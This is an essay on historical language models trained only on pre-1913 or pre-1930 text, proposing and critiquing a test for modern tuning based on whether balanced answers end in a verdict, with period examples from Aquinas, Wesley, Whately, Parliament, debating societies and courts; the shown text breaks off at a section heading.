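# Verdict or suspended judgment: telling period argument from trained hedging in historical language models

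## Historical language models and the test of a final verdict

A historical language model, which some builders call a vintage or history language model, is trained from scratch only on text from before a fixed date, such as the end of 1913 or of 1930. Its answers are interesting mainly as evidence of how people of the period wrote and reasoned, and they are good evidence only if nothing later has shaped them. Later influence can enter through the training text or through the tuning that teaches the model to converse. Modern AI models often take part in that tuning, and they tend to set out both sides of a contested question and then decline to judge. One proposed test is to check for this habit at the end of an answer.

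Suppose someone asks a model with a cutoff of 1913 whether women should have the vote. Here are two invented answers. One might run:

> Some object that women do not bear arms, and that those who cannot defend the State ought not to direct it. But neither do clergymen or men of seventy bear arms, and nobody proposes to strike them from the register. Others hold that a husband already speaks for his wife with his vote, but the widow who pays her rates has no husband to speak for her. These objections fail, and Parliament ought to grant the franchise without delay.

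The other might run:

> Supporters of women's suffrage argue that those who pay taxes and obey the laws should have a voice in making them. Opponents argue that politics would draw women away from the home, and that many women do not want the vote. Both sides raise serious points. Reasonable people differ, and whether women should vote depends on how one weighs individual rights against social stability.

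Both answers are balanced arguments, meaning they give reasons on more than one side of a question. The answer about clergymen and widows ends in a verdict, a final commitment on the question, whether a ruling, a reported vote or judgment, or an exhortation to act. The answer about rights and stability has an open ending, meaning it ends without a verdict.

### Why people build them

The main reason is hindsight. Commercial models "cannot forget", as Göttlich, Loibner and Voth put it in *History LLMs*, their account of a workshop in Zurich. A model trained on texts about the Second World War uses that knowledge in answering any question about the Munich Agreement of 1938, and no prompt fully removes it. If such a model seems to predict an event, it may be reproducing information from its training data, an error researchers call lookahead bias.

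The remedy is to leave later text out of the training data from the start. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on about 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model, talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes similar models of Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) presents one of classical Chinese.

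Some uses of historical language models have little to do with opinions. Levine and colleagues tested whether a model that has never read about digital computers can learn a programming language from a few examples. Social scientists and historians are more interested in attitudes. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, from the history newsletter Res Obscura, predicts that researchers will combine such models into simulated debates and legal cases.

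One experiment already depends on a historical model's moral judgments. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 240 people to talkie or to GPT-5.5, a modern model, and had them predict whether their model would call various contested situations good, bad or neither. Participants rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, both before and after the task. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale in the talkie group, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to talkie does not establish what people of the time believed. Still, the talkie group changed their view of the past after seeing its judgments, and if modern tuning had altered some of those judgments, part of what they learned was about the 2020s.

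### Two stages of training

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is called a base model. *Wieszcz-XIX* says that such a model "only continues text". Given a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions as if the text were an exam paper. Later tuning, called post-training, turns the base model into a conversation partner and usually has two parts.

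In supervised tuning, developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good answers to make those answers more probable. From these examples, the model learns the form of a conversation and whatever manners and opinions the answers contain.

In preference tuning, the training data consist of competing answers to the same prompt, labeled to show which one was preferred by a person or by a judge model, an AI model that scores another model's answers. Training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely, either directly or through a separate reward model trained to predict those labels.

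A cutoff date on the training text governs only the first stage of training. Nobody alive in 2026 can write example answers as an adult of 1913 would have, and a modern AI model cannot be relied on to do so either. Luo and colleagues conclude that both usual sources of tuning data would bring back the modern perspectives the cutoff was supposed to exclude. Levine and colleagues likewise expected ready-made chat data to "bake in" modern ideas of what a chat assistant should be like. The same problem arises in financial forecasting, where the cutoffs are recent, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) applies its rule against later text to each stage separately.

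In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how easily tuning changes the stances of modern base models. They tuned the same models on two popular collections of example answers, both used mainly to teach models to follow instructions. WildChat consists of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, and 72.3% of the examples they sampled on contested topics were neutral. After tuning on WildChat, a small Llama model's average probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, roughly reaching its peak within the first tenth of training. The other collection, Alpaca, leaned towards supportive answers, and the same model tuned on it became more supportive of immigration but hardly more neutral.

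Preference tuning on standard data then changed these stances very little, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one of the methods they tried shifted the models' stances substantially. These results suggest that a historical model could acquire a habit of neutrality from examples that nobody chose for their neutrality, although the experiment used no historical models and classified the stance of whole answers rather than how they ended.

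Removing contested topics from the tuning data may not be enough. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained "teacher" models to favour the opinions of particular demographic groups. They then trained smaller "student" models on the teachers' answers to ordinary task questions, including school arithmetic. In every comparison, students whose teachers had opposite leanings differed in the same direction as their teachers, although the training data contained no explicit opinion questions. The study measured opinions as choices among survey options. Whether a reluctance to choose would also transfer is unknown, though there is little reason to assume that it could not.

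### Why a leaked value is harder to find than a leaked fact

A leaked fact has a date, so it can be checked against a model's cutoff. Talkie, which has a 1930 cutoff, named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936. TypewriterLM stated that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and its builders found a likely source in a volume from a series that began in 1882. The volume had probably passed their filter because the catalogue listed it under the year the series began. They could also count such errors by asking the model about more than a thousand events from after the cutoff and checking its answers against a reference.

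Even datable material can go unnoticed. Liu audited the Chinese model's training text and found writing from after its cutoff, but none of the probes run on the finished model revealed it.

Values are harder to check, because they have no answer key. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that social values from after 1913 may have leaked into TypewriterLM without their evaluation catching them, and call this "difficult to detect", since someone has to elicit particular answers and then judge them. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, a benchmark of how well models represent the century before 1931, point out that people in 1876 differed from one another as much as people in 2026 do. A model's answer on women's suffrage doesn't prove whether its values are modern or from the period, because many people in 1913 favoured suffrage, and a modern model can write an answer against it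 on request.

### The test

The test is to check whether a balanced answer ends in a verdict, and to treat an open ending as a sign of modern tuning. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on which side the answer takes. It rests on the idea that period argument usually closed with a ruling, a vote or an exhortation, while present-day assistants close with "it depends" or "reasonable people differ". No published study appears to have run the test on a historical language model.

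A writer may leave a question open and defend that as the right conclusion, for example because the evidence is equal or lacking. This is reasoned suspension of judgment. A model may also leave a question open because post-training rewarded not taking sides, which is trained hedging. The test is meant to detect trained hedging, but it detects only the open ending, which either can produce.

It can be hard to tell whether an answer ends in a verdict. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports talkie's answer when asked whether a second world war was coming. The answer began with a no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It then included a warning about "smouldering animosities" in Europe and ended with the conclusion that peace depended on a "multitude of factors, none of which can safely be neglected". Someone who reads only the last sentence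 will call that an open ending, while someone who reads the whole answer may see a verdict at the start that was never withdrawn. Whoever applies the test needs a rule for such cases before seeing the answers.

The wording of the question also matters. Yakura and colleagues gave their models unfinished sentences, with one gap for a moral judgment and another for the reason. That format suited their purpose, but it strongly encourages a judgment even from a model that would hedge if asked an open question. The test has to let the model end with either a verdict or suspended judgment.

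The test also combines two claims that can fail separately. The first, that open endings indicate modern tuning, fails if period writers often left questions open. The second, that verdicts indicate no modern tuning, fails if modern tuning often leaves a model willing to take sides. The Alpaca result is a reason to take that possibility seriously, because tuning on modern answers made a model more supportive, not more neutral. A historical model tuned on similar data might give firm verdicts whose content came from the 2020s.

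### Errors and likelihood ratios

The test counts an open ending as a sign of modern tuning, so it gives a false positive when an answer ends without a verdict for some other reason. It gives a false negative when modern tuning has shaped an answer that still ends in a verdict.

A wet doorstep in the morning suggests that it rained overnight, but the step can also be wet without rain or dry after it. Suppose the step is wet after nine in ten rainy nights and, because a neighbour sometimes washes it, after three in ten dry nights. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sign appears when the suspected cause is present than when it is absent. For the wet step, it is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3.

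If it rains on 10 nights out of 40, the step will be wet after 9 of the rainy nights and 9 of the 30 dry ones. When the step is wet, the chance that it rained is therefore only one half, even though a wet step is three times as likely after a rainy night as after a dry one. That ratio measures how strong a sign of rain the wet step is, but how confident we should be that it rained also depends on how common rain is.

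A dry step occurs after 1 rainy night in 10 and 7 dry nights in 10, so its ratio is one seventh. A ratio below one counts against the suspected cause. In this example, the dry step is the more informative observation.

The two claims in the test need separate ratios for the same reason. Let *t* be the share of balanced answers that end open when modern tuning has shaped them, and *u* the share when it has not. Then

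- the likelihood ratio of an open ending is *t* / *u*;
- the likelihood ratio of a verdict is (1 − *t*) / (1 − *u*).

If both shares are small, *t* / *u* can still be large while the ratio for a verdict stays close to one. An open ending would then be strong evidence of modern tuning, while a verdict would provide almost no evidence either way.

### One answer and many

A single answer is a poor basis for judging a model, because models usually generate text partly at random, and the same question can produce a verdict one time and an open ending the next. For this reason, Yakura and colleagues sampled repeatedly on each item. The phrasing of the question adds more variation. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) collects earlier findings that the opinions models express can be inconsistent and can shift with the format of the prompt.

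Bhatia and colleagues asked every model 50 questions on each of 11 topics and drew five answers to each question, 2,750 answers in all. A judge model then classified the stance of each answer, and its classifications agreed with the researchers' own on 92% of a sample of 100. The same procedure could measure the share of a model's balanced answers that end without a verdict, if the judge classified endings instead of stances.

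A model's rate of open endings needs a baseline for comparison, preferably the endings of period texts on similar questions. In earlier work, Underwood and colleagues found that readers could tell authentic historical passages from AI imitations when they saw the two together, but could not necessarily rate a passage shown on its own. The 2,750 answers are also not all independent evidence. Five answers to one question tend to resemble each other, and an oddly worded question can push all five the same way, so it would be a mistake to multiply their likelihood ratios together as if they were independent. Asking a wide range of questions helps more than repeating a few many times. With enough questions, a researcher might show that tuning had raised a model's rate of open endings without being able to say which of those endings it had caused.

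## Objections answered and a ruling given: the scholastic article, the sermon and the rhetoric manual

The test's baseline is how period writers ended balanced arguments. The forms most favourable to the test are those in which a writer sets out the opposing case in order to answer it. The most regular of these is the scholastic article, a form of medieval university writing. English preachers often followed a similar order, and some writers of rhetoric manuals recommended parts of it to anyone arguing a case.

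### An article of the *Summa*

Thomas Aquinas wrote the *Summa Theologica* in the thirteenth century as a long series of questions, each treated in a unit called an article. The article on whether God exists (Part I, question 2, article 3) is a short one. In the 1947 English edition of Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*, it has four parts:

1. **Objections.** Aquinas begins with two arguments that God does not exist. One is that an infinitely good being would leave no room for evil, and yet there is evil in the world. The other is that nature and human will already account for everything we see, so there is no need to suppose a God as well.
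2. **"On the contrary".** He sets against these a single line from Exodus, in which God says "I am Who am". He doesn't argue from it here.
3. **"I answer that".** He rules that God's existence can be proved in five ways, and gives all five. The argument from motion is that whatever moves is moved by something else, and that this chain must have a beginning, because without a first mover nothing later in the chain would move. Everyone, he says, understands this first mover to be God.
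4. **Replies.** He answers the objection from evil with Augustine's view that God allows evil in order to bring good out of it. To the other objection he replies that nature and human will themselves depend on a higher cause.

Aquinas gives his ruling in the middle of the article. The last sentence is about why changeable things need an unchangeable first principle, so someone who read only that sentence would find a confident claim but no direct answer to whether God exists. Reading only the opening would be worse, because right after the question Aquinas writes, "It seems that God does not exist".

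A ruling can also look like a refusal to rule. Two articles earlier, Aquinas asks whether God's existence is self-evident. He answers that it is self-evident in itself but not to us, because we do not know what God is. This resembles "it depends", but Aquinas settles the question by saying which case applies to human beings. The invented modern answer on women's suffrage did not say which case applied.

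### When the form reached English readers

English training text could include this form through the English Dominicans' translation of the *Summa*. *The Gilby Summa* (2021), an article about a later translation, dates the Dominican volumes to 1912–25 and the start of the project to 1910. McNabb (1921), in *The "Summa" of St. Thomas in English*, dates the first volume to eleven years before he was writing. On either dating, training text with a 1913 cutoff could include only some of the volumes, and text with a 1930 cutoff could include them all.

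The dates show that builders could have included the translation, but not that they did. A library record of the Dominican translation lists 22 volumes, and even at a million tokens each, one copy would make up less than a ten-thousandth of talkie's 260 billion tokens. If historical language models have learned to answer objections and then rule, they probably learned it mostly from other kinds of writing.

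### The sermon and its application

Sermons are one likely source. Protestant preachers commonly took a biblical text, drew a doctrine from it, gave reasons for the doctrine, answered objections and applied the result to their listeners.

John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, kept close to this plan in *The Duty of Constant Communion* (1787). He argues that every Christian should receive the Lord's Supper as often as possible, because Christ commanded it and it does people good. He then answers people's excuses for staying away, including that they were unworthy, that they had no time to prepare and that frequent communion would lessen their reverence. He replies to those who plead unworthiness that nobody deserves any of God's mercies, and that this is no reason to refuse one. He closes by summarizing his answers, which he hopes anyone who has stayed away for these reasons will take to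 heart.

The application of a sermon is meant to move its hearers to act, which argument alone does not do. Richard Whately, in *Elements of Rhetoric*, divides persuasion into argument, which shows that a course of action will achieve an end, and exhortation, which makes people want the end enough to act. He observes that nobody is indifferent to a happy immortality, yet much of a preacher's work is to urge people into efforts they already know to be necessary.

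Sermons are harder to use as a baseline because many end by urging hearers to do a duty that they have neglected but nobody disputes. These sermons have no opposing case to weigh, so they provide little evidence of how people ended balanced arguments. Wesley's sermon belongs in the baseline because he states the contrary arguments and answers them.

Not every sermon ends on its main point, either. Hugh Blair, an Edinburgh minister and professor, gives advice on endings in *Lecture XXXII. Conduct of a Discourse*, part of his *Lectures on Rhetoric and Belles Lettres* (1783). He notes that preachers commonly conclude with inferences from what they have said, and warns them against inferences that open a new subject. He also praises the French bishop Bossuet for ending a funeral oration by speaking of his own grey hairs and failing voice.

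### What the manuals recommended

Whately, whose manual first appeared in 1828, treats the writer as an advocate. In his account, the philosopher or judge finds out the truth, and the advocate proves it to others. Even philosophers become advocates when they sit down to write, because by then they should have finished investigating and reached their conclusions. A writer who follows Whately therefore has a verdict before starting the first sentence, however many objections come after it.

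Whately calls stating an opinion first and then giving the reasons "the usual and natural way of speaking or writing". He makes an exception for conclusions that would offend the audience. In those cases, he advises the writer to establish the principles first and keep the conclusion out of sight, or "mask the battery". Blair draws much the same distinction and thinks few subjects suit concealment.

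Whately advises that objections should generally come in the middle, nearer the beginning than the end. A writer who leaves them until last risks a prejudiced hearing from people who think he has overlooked them. If the objections are strong and widely known, or if an opponent has just stated them, he may do better to refute them first. If he cannot answer them properly until he has made his own case, he should mention them early and promise to return to them. This order differs from Aquinas's, in which the replies come last.

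Whately also advises writers to state objections "in their full force", at least when they can answer them satisfactorily. This condition matters when scoring period texts, because an author who answers every objection may have raised only those he could answer.

One passage in Whately comes close to the language of a present-day assistant. Outside strict science, he writes, "there may be sound Arguments and valid objections on both sides". He quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that there are objections to both a plenum (a universe with no empty space) and a vacuum, though one of the two must be true. Whately still asks which side is more probable, and he allows a writer to admit that an objection is unanswerable if weightier ones count against every alternative.

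His verdicts can also be moderate. Against a deep-rooted prejudice, he thinks that convincing people an opinion is decidedly more probable than its opposite works better than piling up proofs that only a fool could disagree. A scorer who expected every period verdict to be emphatic would miss them.

Whately considers a summary of the arguments the most appropriate and most common ending for a long composition. Blair's main rule is to put last whatever the speaker wants the case to rest on. When the whole discourse has been argumentative, he too recommends summing up the arguments. Neither suggests closing with the balance of opinion, though Blair's lecture has no rule on answering objections.

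### What a reader could score

These forms have three features that a reader could look for in a model's answer:

- **The writer marks the opposing case as someone else's.** The marker may be a named opponent, "some object that", or only Aquinas's impersonal "It seems that".
- **The opposing case receives a reply.** An admission that the objection stands but is outweighed should count as a reply, since Whately allows for it.
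- **The writer answers the question in his own voice.** This is the verdict, and the other two features cannot replace it. A modern assistant can attribute each argument to its supporters, give the usual reply to each and still decline to judge.

The writer's own voice can be hard to identify. Whately describes how Edmund Burke, writing in the character of Lord Bolingbroke, turned Bolingbroke's arguments against the Church into arguments against civil government. Whately had published a pamphlet that pretended to doubt the accepted accounts of Napoleon, to ridicule similar doubts about scripture, and some readers took it seriously. A scorer who took either work literally would record a firm verdict that its author did not hold.

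The position of the verdict causes trouble more often, because it varies even among writers who have no doubt of the answer.

| Form | Where the verdict stands | What comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Aquinas on whether God exists | in the middle | a reply to an objection |
| Wesley on communion | near the start, as the doctrine | a recapitulation and an appeal |
| Whately's usual order | at the start | often a recapitulation |
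| Whately's order for a hostile audience | after the principles that support it | often a recapitulation |

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 90 of 100 period arguments contain a verdict, but 30 of those 90 give it early and end on something else. A scorer who reads the whole text will count 10 open endings, while one who reads only the last sentence will count 40. Suppose also that a model with trained hedging leaves 80 of 100 answers open and ends the other 20 with a verdict. The likelihood ratio of an open ending is then 8 (80/10) for the first scorer and only 2 (80/40) for the second.

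The test would therefore work better if it counted any verdict the writer gives and never takes back, wherever it appears. Under that rule, talkie's opening "no" about a second world war would count unless its later warnings withdrew it.

### How usual the form was

None of this establishes how often period writers ended a balanced argument with a verdict. The manuals are evidence of what people taught, and they stayed in print for a long time. A New York publisher was still printing Whately's manual in 1880, and a newer textbook, *The Theory and Practice of Argumentation and Debate* (Ketcham, 1914), had gone through three reprints by March 1917. But a rule is sometimes evidence that people were doing the opposite. Whately wrote mainly for unpractised writers, and he complains that they put too much weight on refutation and waste effort on objections they could safely have conceded.

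A more serious problem with relying on Whately is that he limits his subject to argumentative composition and assumes that the writer has already reached a conclusion. This excludes writers who weighed a question and remained undecided, the ones who would produce open endings. His manual would look much the same whether such writers were rare or common. When he and Blair do comment on actual practice, as in Whately's remark that recapitulation is the most frequent close, they give their impressions as experienced readers and offer no counts.

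McNabb's article is some evidence that the scholastic form was unusual in English. He complained in 1921 that modern philosophers and theologians had no common method for showing readers what thesis they supported and what their arguments were. He had helped to prepare the translation of Aquinas and was recommending it as a remedy, so he may have exaggerated. Still, he could hardly have made the complaint if most of his contemporaries had set out objections, a ruling and replies. More than 20,000 copies of the translated volumes had sold by then, so people wanted to read Aquinas, but they did not necessarily write like him.

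Even Aquinas does not always give a ruling. New Advent's *Question 74. All the seven days in common*, which reproduces the 1920 edition of the Dominican translation, includes an article on whether the seven days of creation were really one day. Augustine thought they were a single day shown under seven aspects, while other commentators thought they followed one another in time. Under the heading "I answer that", Aquinas explains where the two readings agree and lists four differences. He then declines to choose and, "to be impartial", answers the arguments on both sides. In the next article, on the wording of Genesis, he leaves out "I answer that" and goes straight from seven objections to seven replies, several of which give Augustine's interpretation alongside other writers'. Freddoso's modern translation, *Question 74. All Seven Days in General*, has the same features, so they do not come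 from the older translation.

A program that searched for the words "I answer that" would wrongly count the article on the seven days as a ruling. A careful human scorer would count it as an open ending, and under the test a medieval theologian's restraint would then count as a sign of modern tuning. One article can't show how common such endings are. Measuring that would require sampling period texts that argue both sides of a question, without choosing them for their endings, and counting how many give a verdict.

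## Debates settled by a vote or a judgment: Parliament, debating societies and courts

Aquinas and Wesley answered the questions they raised, but in a parliament, a debating society or a court, the people who argue a question usually don't settle it. Members vote, an audience raises its hands, or a judge or jury decides, and the record of the decision may appear many pages away from the arguments.

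### Mill's amendment of 1867

On 20 May 1867 the House of Commons was working through a bill to give more men the vote. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, then MP for Westminster, moved to replace the word "man" in one clause with "person". This gave MPs their first chance to vote on women's suffrage, according to Rix (2025) in *‘The only really important public service I performed’*.

Hansard, the published record of parliamentary debates, shows that Mill's opening speech had much the same plan as Wesley's sermon. He asked whether anything could justify excluding half the community, and then answered the usual objections. He said that voting would no more distract women from their duties than it made men neglect their shops. Many women had petitioned for the vote, he said, and those who did not want it need not use it. He also rejected the claim that male relatives already represented women,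 since people said the same of employers and their workmen, and workmen still needed other protection. He ended by predicting that the House would one day grant women the vote and never repent of it.

Seven other members spoke. Karslake warned that votes for single women would lead to votes for wives, and said that no lady in Essex had asked him to support the change. Laing admitted that most people might be unable to give a single argument against Mill, but he trusted their instinct over Mill's logic. In support, Fawcett said that every argument for enfranchising working men applied equally to women, and Bowyer said that women who paid taxes ought to be represented. Denman, who had arrived undecided, said he would have to vote with Mill unless he heard better opposing arguments. One member asked Mill to withdraw the motion and spare everyone embarrassment, and another supported it with a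 joke about diamond earrings.

In his reply, Mill complained that his opponents had attacked proposals he had not made, such as votes for married women. He declined to discuss these changes, and ended by saying they would happen if general opinion came to favour them. Someone who read only this reply might think Mill avoided commitment.

The committee then voted on whether the word "man" should stay in the clause, so an Aye was a vote against Mill. There were 196 Ayes and 73 Noes. Rix puts Mill's support at 75, which includes the two tellers who counted the votes on his side, Mill himself and Russell Gurney.

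Five of the eight speakers favoured the amendment, yet the House rejected it by more than two to one. Most members who voted had given no reasons. Bowyer had challenged Gladstone, the Liberal leader, to say where he stood, but Gladstone did not speak and voted against Mill. The opening speech and the debate thus end in opposite verdicts. Either would count as a verdict, but a scorer who had only Karslake's speech or only Mill's reply would not know how the House had decided.

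### How far a speech reveals the vote

The speeches of 1867 predicted how each speaker would vote better than they predicted the result. Mill, Fawcett, Bowyer and Denman all spoke for the women's suffrage amendment, and the division list shows that all four voted for it. Denman is the hardest of the four to score, because he never said that women should have the vote, only how he would vote if nobody changed his mind.

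Researchers have tried to predict such votes by computer. In 2018 Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro classified individual speeches from Hansard in *'Aye' or 'no'?*, which is listed in the review *Sentiment and position-taking analysis of parliamentary debates* (2019). In 2020 they released ParlVote, a larger collection of Commons speeches, each labelled with its speaker's vote. They compared a simple classifier based on word counts with one built on BERT, a neural language model. The simple classifier did best in many of their settings, though the BERT version did best with the most data. They concluded that there was still much room for improvement.

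A program can predict a vote wrongly even when the speaker took a clear position. Members sometimes vote with their party against what they argued in their speeches, and the program can miss a joke. It must also be given the question the House was voting on, because a program that counted every Aye as support for the mover would get all the votes of 1867 backwards. A vote does not always reflect a settled opinion, either. Mill said that the radical MP John Bright had been decidedly against him ten days before the debate, but Bright voted for the amendment and then, Rix notes, against women's suffrage in 1876.

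The test should therefore give a judge model the question as well as the answer. Human readers would probably have little trouble recognising commitment in most of the 1867 speeches, but software may not detect it as easily.

### Votes in the London debating societies

In late eighteenth-century London, people paid a few pence to attend debating societies, where they heard a question argued and then voted on it. Donna Andrew collected the societies' newspaper notices in *London Debating Societies: 1776–1799*.

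A notice for April 1776 in the London Record Society's *London debates* (1994) closely resembles the kind of answer the test is meant for. The question was whether vice or virtue gives more pleasure. Speakers for vice said that virtue keeps people from many enjoyments, speakers for virtue said that every sin brings pain, and the arguments for virtue "prevailed". The notice reports the whole debate and its verdict in three sentences.

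Most notices give no reasons for either side, and many give no result. A count of three stretches of the collection came out as follows:

| Period | Notices of debates | Decision reported | Adjourned or doubtful | No result given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1776 | 66 | 34 | 3 | 29 |
| 31 December 1787 to 31 March 1788 | 44 | 19 | 2 | 23 |
| 1792 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 19 |

Only 54 of the 130 notices report a decision, but audiences may have decided the other questions too. In the London Record Society's *Introduction* (1994) to the collection, Andrew explains that she gave outcomes where she knew them, usually from the following week's advertisement. If a society did not advertise its result, the vote is missing from the record. The London Record Society's notices for 1792 mostly announce only the question. The one result they report is an almost unanimous vote by nearly six hundred people to give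 up West Indian produce until the slave trade ended.

The count also depends on whether the unit is a notice or a question. In 1788 the society at Coachmakers' Hall spent five evenings debating whether abolishing the slave trade would be consistent with Britain's political and commercial interests. The London Record Society prints five notices for these evenings, and only the last reports a decision, that total abolition would not be consistent with those interests. Counting notices gives one verdict in five, even though the society did decide the question.

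Two weeks earlier, another society had voted against the slave trade when asked whether justice, Christianity, policy or humanity could justify it. The two results are consistent because the questions differed, and an audience could think the trade both wrong and profitable. That March, a third society voted that women's abilities entitled them to university honours, the vote and seats in Parliament, 79 years before Mill's amendment. The notice praises the debate for its wit and pleasantry, so some of the audience may not have voted seriously.

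Some of the 1776 notices would trouble a scorer in other ways:

- The Robin Hood society left a question about the government and the opposition "doubtful" because the room was too crowded to count hands. That is an open ending with nothing to do with anyone's judgment.
- A notice about MPs who held paid government posts says that the arguments are at times "equally clear on both sides". It ends by observing that every party in power does what it condemns when out of power. Yet it had already reported that the audience voted to exclude such members.
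- One notice says that a society decided a question in favour of the politician John Wilkes. A newspaper correspondent reported that the society had struck the question out without debating it.

### Judgments, dissents and "not proven"

In the 1867 debate, Denman said he thought a court would have to read "man" in the bill as giving women the vote, because an earlier Act had provided that masculine words in statutes included females unless otherwise stated. The Court of Common Pleas took up the question in *Chorlton v Lings* (1868), after the bill had become law.

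A written judgment usually sets out the facts and the legal question, goes through counsel's arguments, explains which ones the judge accepts and why, and then decides the case. In *Chorlton v Lings*, counsel for the women relied on the Act that Denman had cited and on evidence that women had voted in earlier centuries. The judges held that women were legally incapable of voting and that the new statute had not changed this. Their ruling ended the case by deciding what the law was, so it did not answer Mill's question about what the law ought to be.

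Judges also leave questions open on purpose. A judge who can decide an appeal on one ground will often say it is unnecessary to give an opinion on the others. Out of context, that sentence could pass for a modern assistant's hedge, but the judge still decides who won. Mill similarly declined to discuss votes for married women because his motion did not include them.

A dissenting judge reaches a conclusion, but it differs from the court's. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the United States Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that segregated railway carriages. Justice Harlan, the only dissenter, argued that the law was unconstitutional. His opinion would count as a verdict under the test, although a model trained on his opinion but on no other account of the case could easily get the result wrong.

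Scottish juries could acquit with either "not guilty" or "not proven". In 1857 an Edinburgh jury found Madeleine Smith not guilty on one charge of poisoning her lover, and returned "not proven" on a second charge and on the charge of murder. "Not proven" settles whether the court should convict her but leaves open whether she killed him, so a scorer has to decide which question counts before reading the text.

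Records of criminal trials often give a verdict without weighing the arguments. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes the printed proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, which cover nearly 200,000 trials between 1674 and 1913. Most outcomes can be classed as convictions or acquittals, and from the 1730s much of the text is the speech of witnesses, defendants, victims and judges. Juries gave no reasons, so a model trained on these trials could learn that a verdict follows the evidence without learning how jurors reasoned from the evidence to the verdict.

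### What a model learns from the record

Historical language models were trained on a good deal of this material. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) describe a model trained on documents from 1800 to 1875, 37% of which are parliamentary or legal texts. The share is much smaller for TypewriterLM, where Luo and colleagues used 193 million tokens of Hansard and 39 million from the Old Bailey, together less than half a percent of the total. They also took a few tuning examples from Hansard. Levine and colleagues list case law among talkie's sources.

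Models read this text in passages of limited length. Grigorian and Yaghoobian joined their documents end to end and split them into sequences of 2,048 tokens. Mill's opening speech alone has more than 4,000 words, so one sequence would hold less than half of it. A sequence ending at the vote would include his short reply and a few of the speeches before it, but not his opening case. TypewriterLM can take in 8,192 tokens at once, probably still too few for the whole debate of roughly 9,000 words.

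Cutting a debate in this way gives a model less practice at connecting a long argument with the decision that followed it, and the model may learn committed speeches without the replies to them. The cut does not directly teach the model to stop before the vote. A model learns to stop from the special marker that Grigorian and Yaghoobian put at the end of each document, and a cut in the middle of a debate has no such marker.

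The effect could be worse if the vote disappears before training. Luo and colleagues removed every paragraph shorter than 100 characters from their largest source, a collection of scanned library books, to get rid of scanning debris. The line reporting the result of Mill's amendment has about 55 characters. This rule would delete the vote and keep the speeches wherever a scanned volume prints such a line as a separate paragraph. It would also delete the judgment from a law report that ends with "Appeal dismissed" on a line of its own. They do not report how often this happened. If the deleted line was the last in its document, the model would learn to stop after the arguments. Dividing a debate into one document per speech would have a similar effect, though most of those speeches would still end with the speaker's own opinion.

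Newspapers and magazines may make up for some of this. The Spectator of 25 May 1867 summarized Mill's arguments, called the speech one of his least telling, and gave the votes on each side, all in one paragraph that could fit in even a short training sequence.

A model that had learned mostly from speeches separated from their debates might answer a question about women's suffrage with a speech for one side. The test is for balanced arguments, so it would not apply. If the model gave speeches for both sides and then stopped, the open ending would be a false positive caused by how the period text was prepared. Researchers could check for this by having the base model continue the opening of a period debate. If the base model also leaves out the vote, post-training cannot be the only cause.

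## Period writing that left the question open

A settled debate can look unsettled when its vote is missing, but some period writers left questions open on purpose. A historical language model could learn to do the same from their books, and a test for trained hedging would then flag its open endings wrongly. Because the examples were picked for their endings, they show where such writing appeared and why writers gave no verdict, but not how common it was. Those reasons may distinguish period writers from a modern assistant better than the ending alone.

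### Sextus and Abelard

Sextus Empiricus, a Greek philosopher who wrote around 200 CE, thought that suspending judgment led to peace of mind. *Skepticism* quotes his definition of a sceptic as someone who balances opposed reasons, suspends judgment and then finds tranquillity. Suspending judgment means neither affirming nor denying a claim, and two claims balance when neither is more credible than the other. In one of his examples, a tower looks round from a distance and square from close by. Sextus reports how it looks from each place and declines to say what shape it really has.

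According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, a Pyrrhonian sceptic has the skill of finding an equal and opposing argument for every argument. Sextus therefore expects a balance before he has heard the question. He ends his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by explaining that a sceptic sometimes uses weak arguments deliberately, because a weak argument is enough for someone who is only slightly overconfident, just as a mild remedy is enough for a mild illness. A model that balanced the arguments on every topic would resemble Sextus as much as it would resemble a modern assistant, so doing this on every topic does not prove that the habit is modern. English readers could find the first book of the *Outlines* in Mary Mills Patrick's *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism*, published in 1899.

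Peter Abelard, a twelfth-century logician and theologian, left questions open for the sake of his students. His *Sic et Non* ("Yes and No") lists 158 questions, and under each he quotes church authorities who seem to contradict one another. He gives general advice on reconciling them, such as checking whether they used a word in different senses, but he doesn't rule on the questions himself. In the prologue, excerpted in the Medieval Sourcebook, he hopes the questions will stir young readers to look for the truth, because "by doubting we come to examine, and by examining we reach the truth". He evidently thought the questions had answers. Aquinas, a century later, also set authorities against each other, but he usually added a ruling.

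The editor's introduction to Abelard's *Prologue to Sic et Non* attributes the repeated charges of heresy against Abelard to the questions he left open. This is doubtful, because the councils that condemned him, at Soissons in 1121 and at Sens about twenty years later, objected to doctrines he had taught, especially about the Trinity.

### A listener's preference in Cicero and Hume

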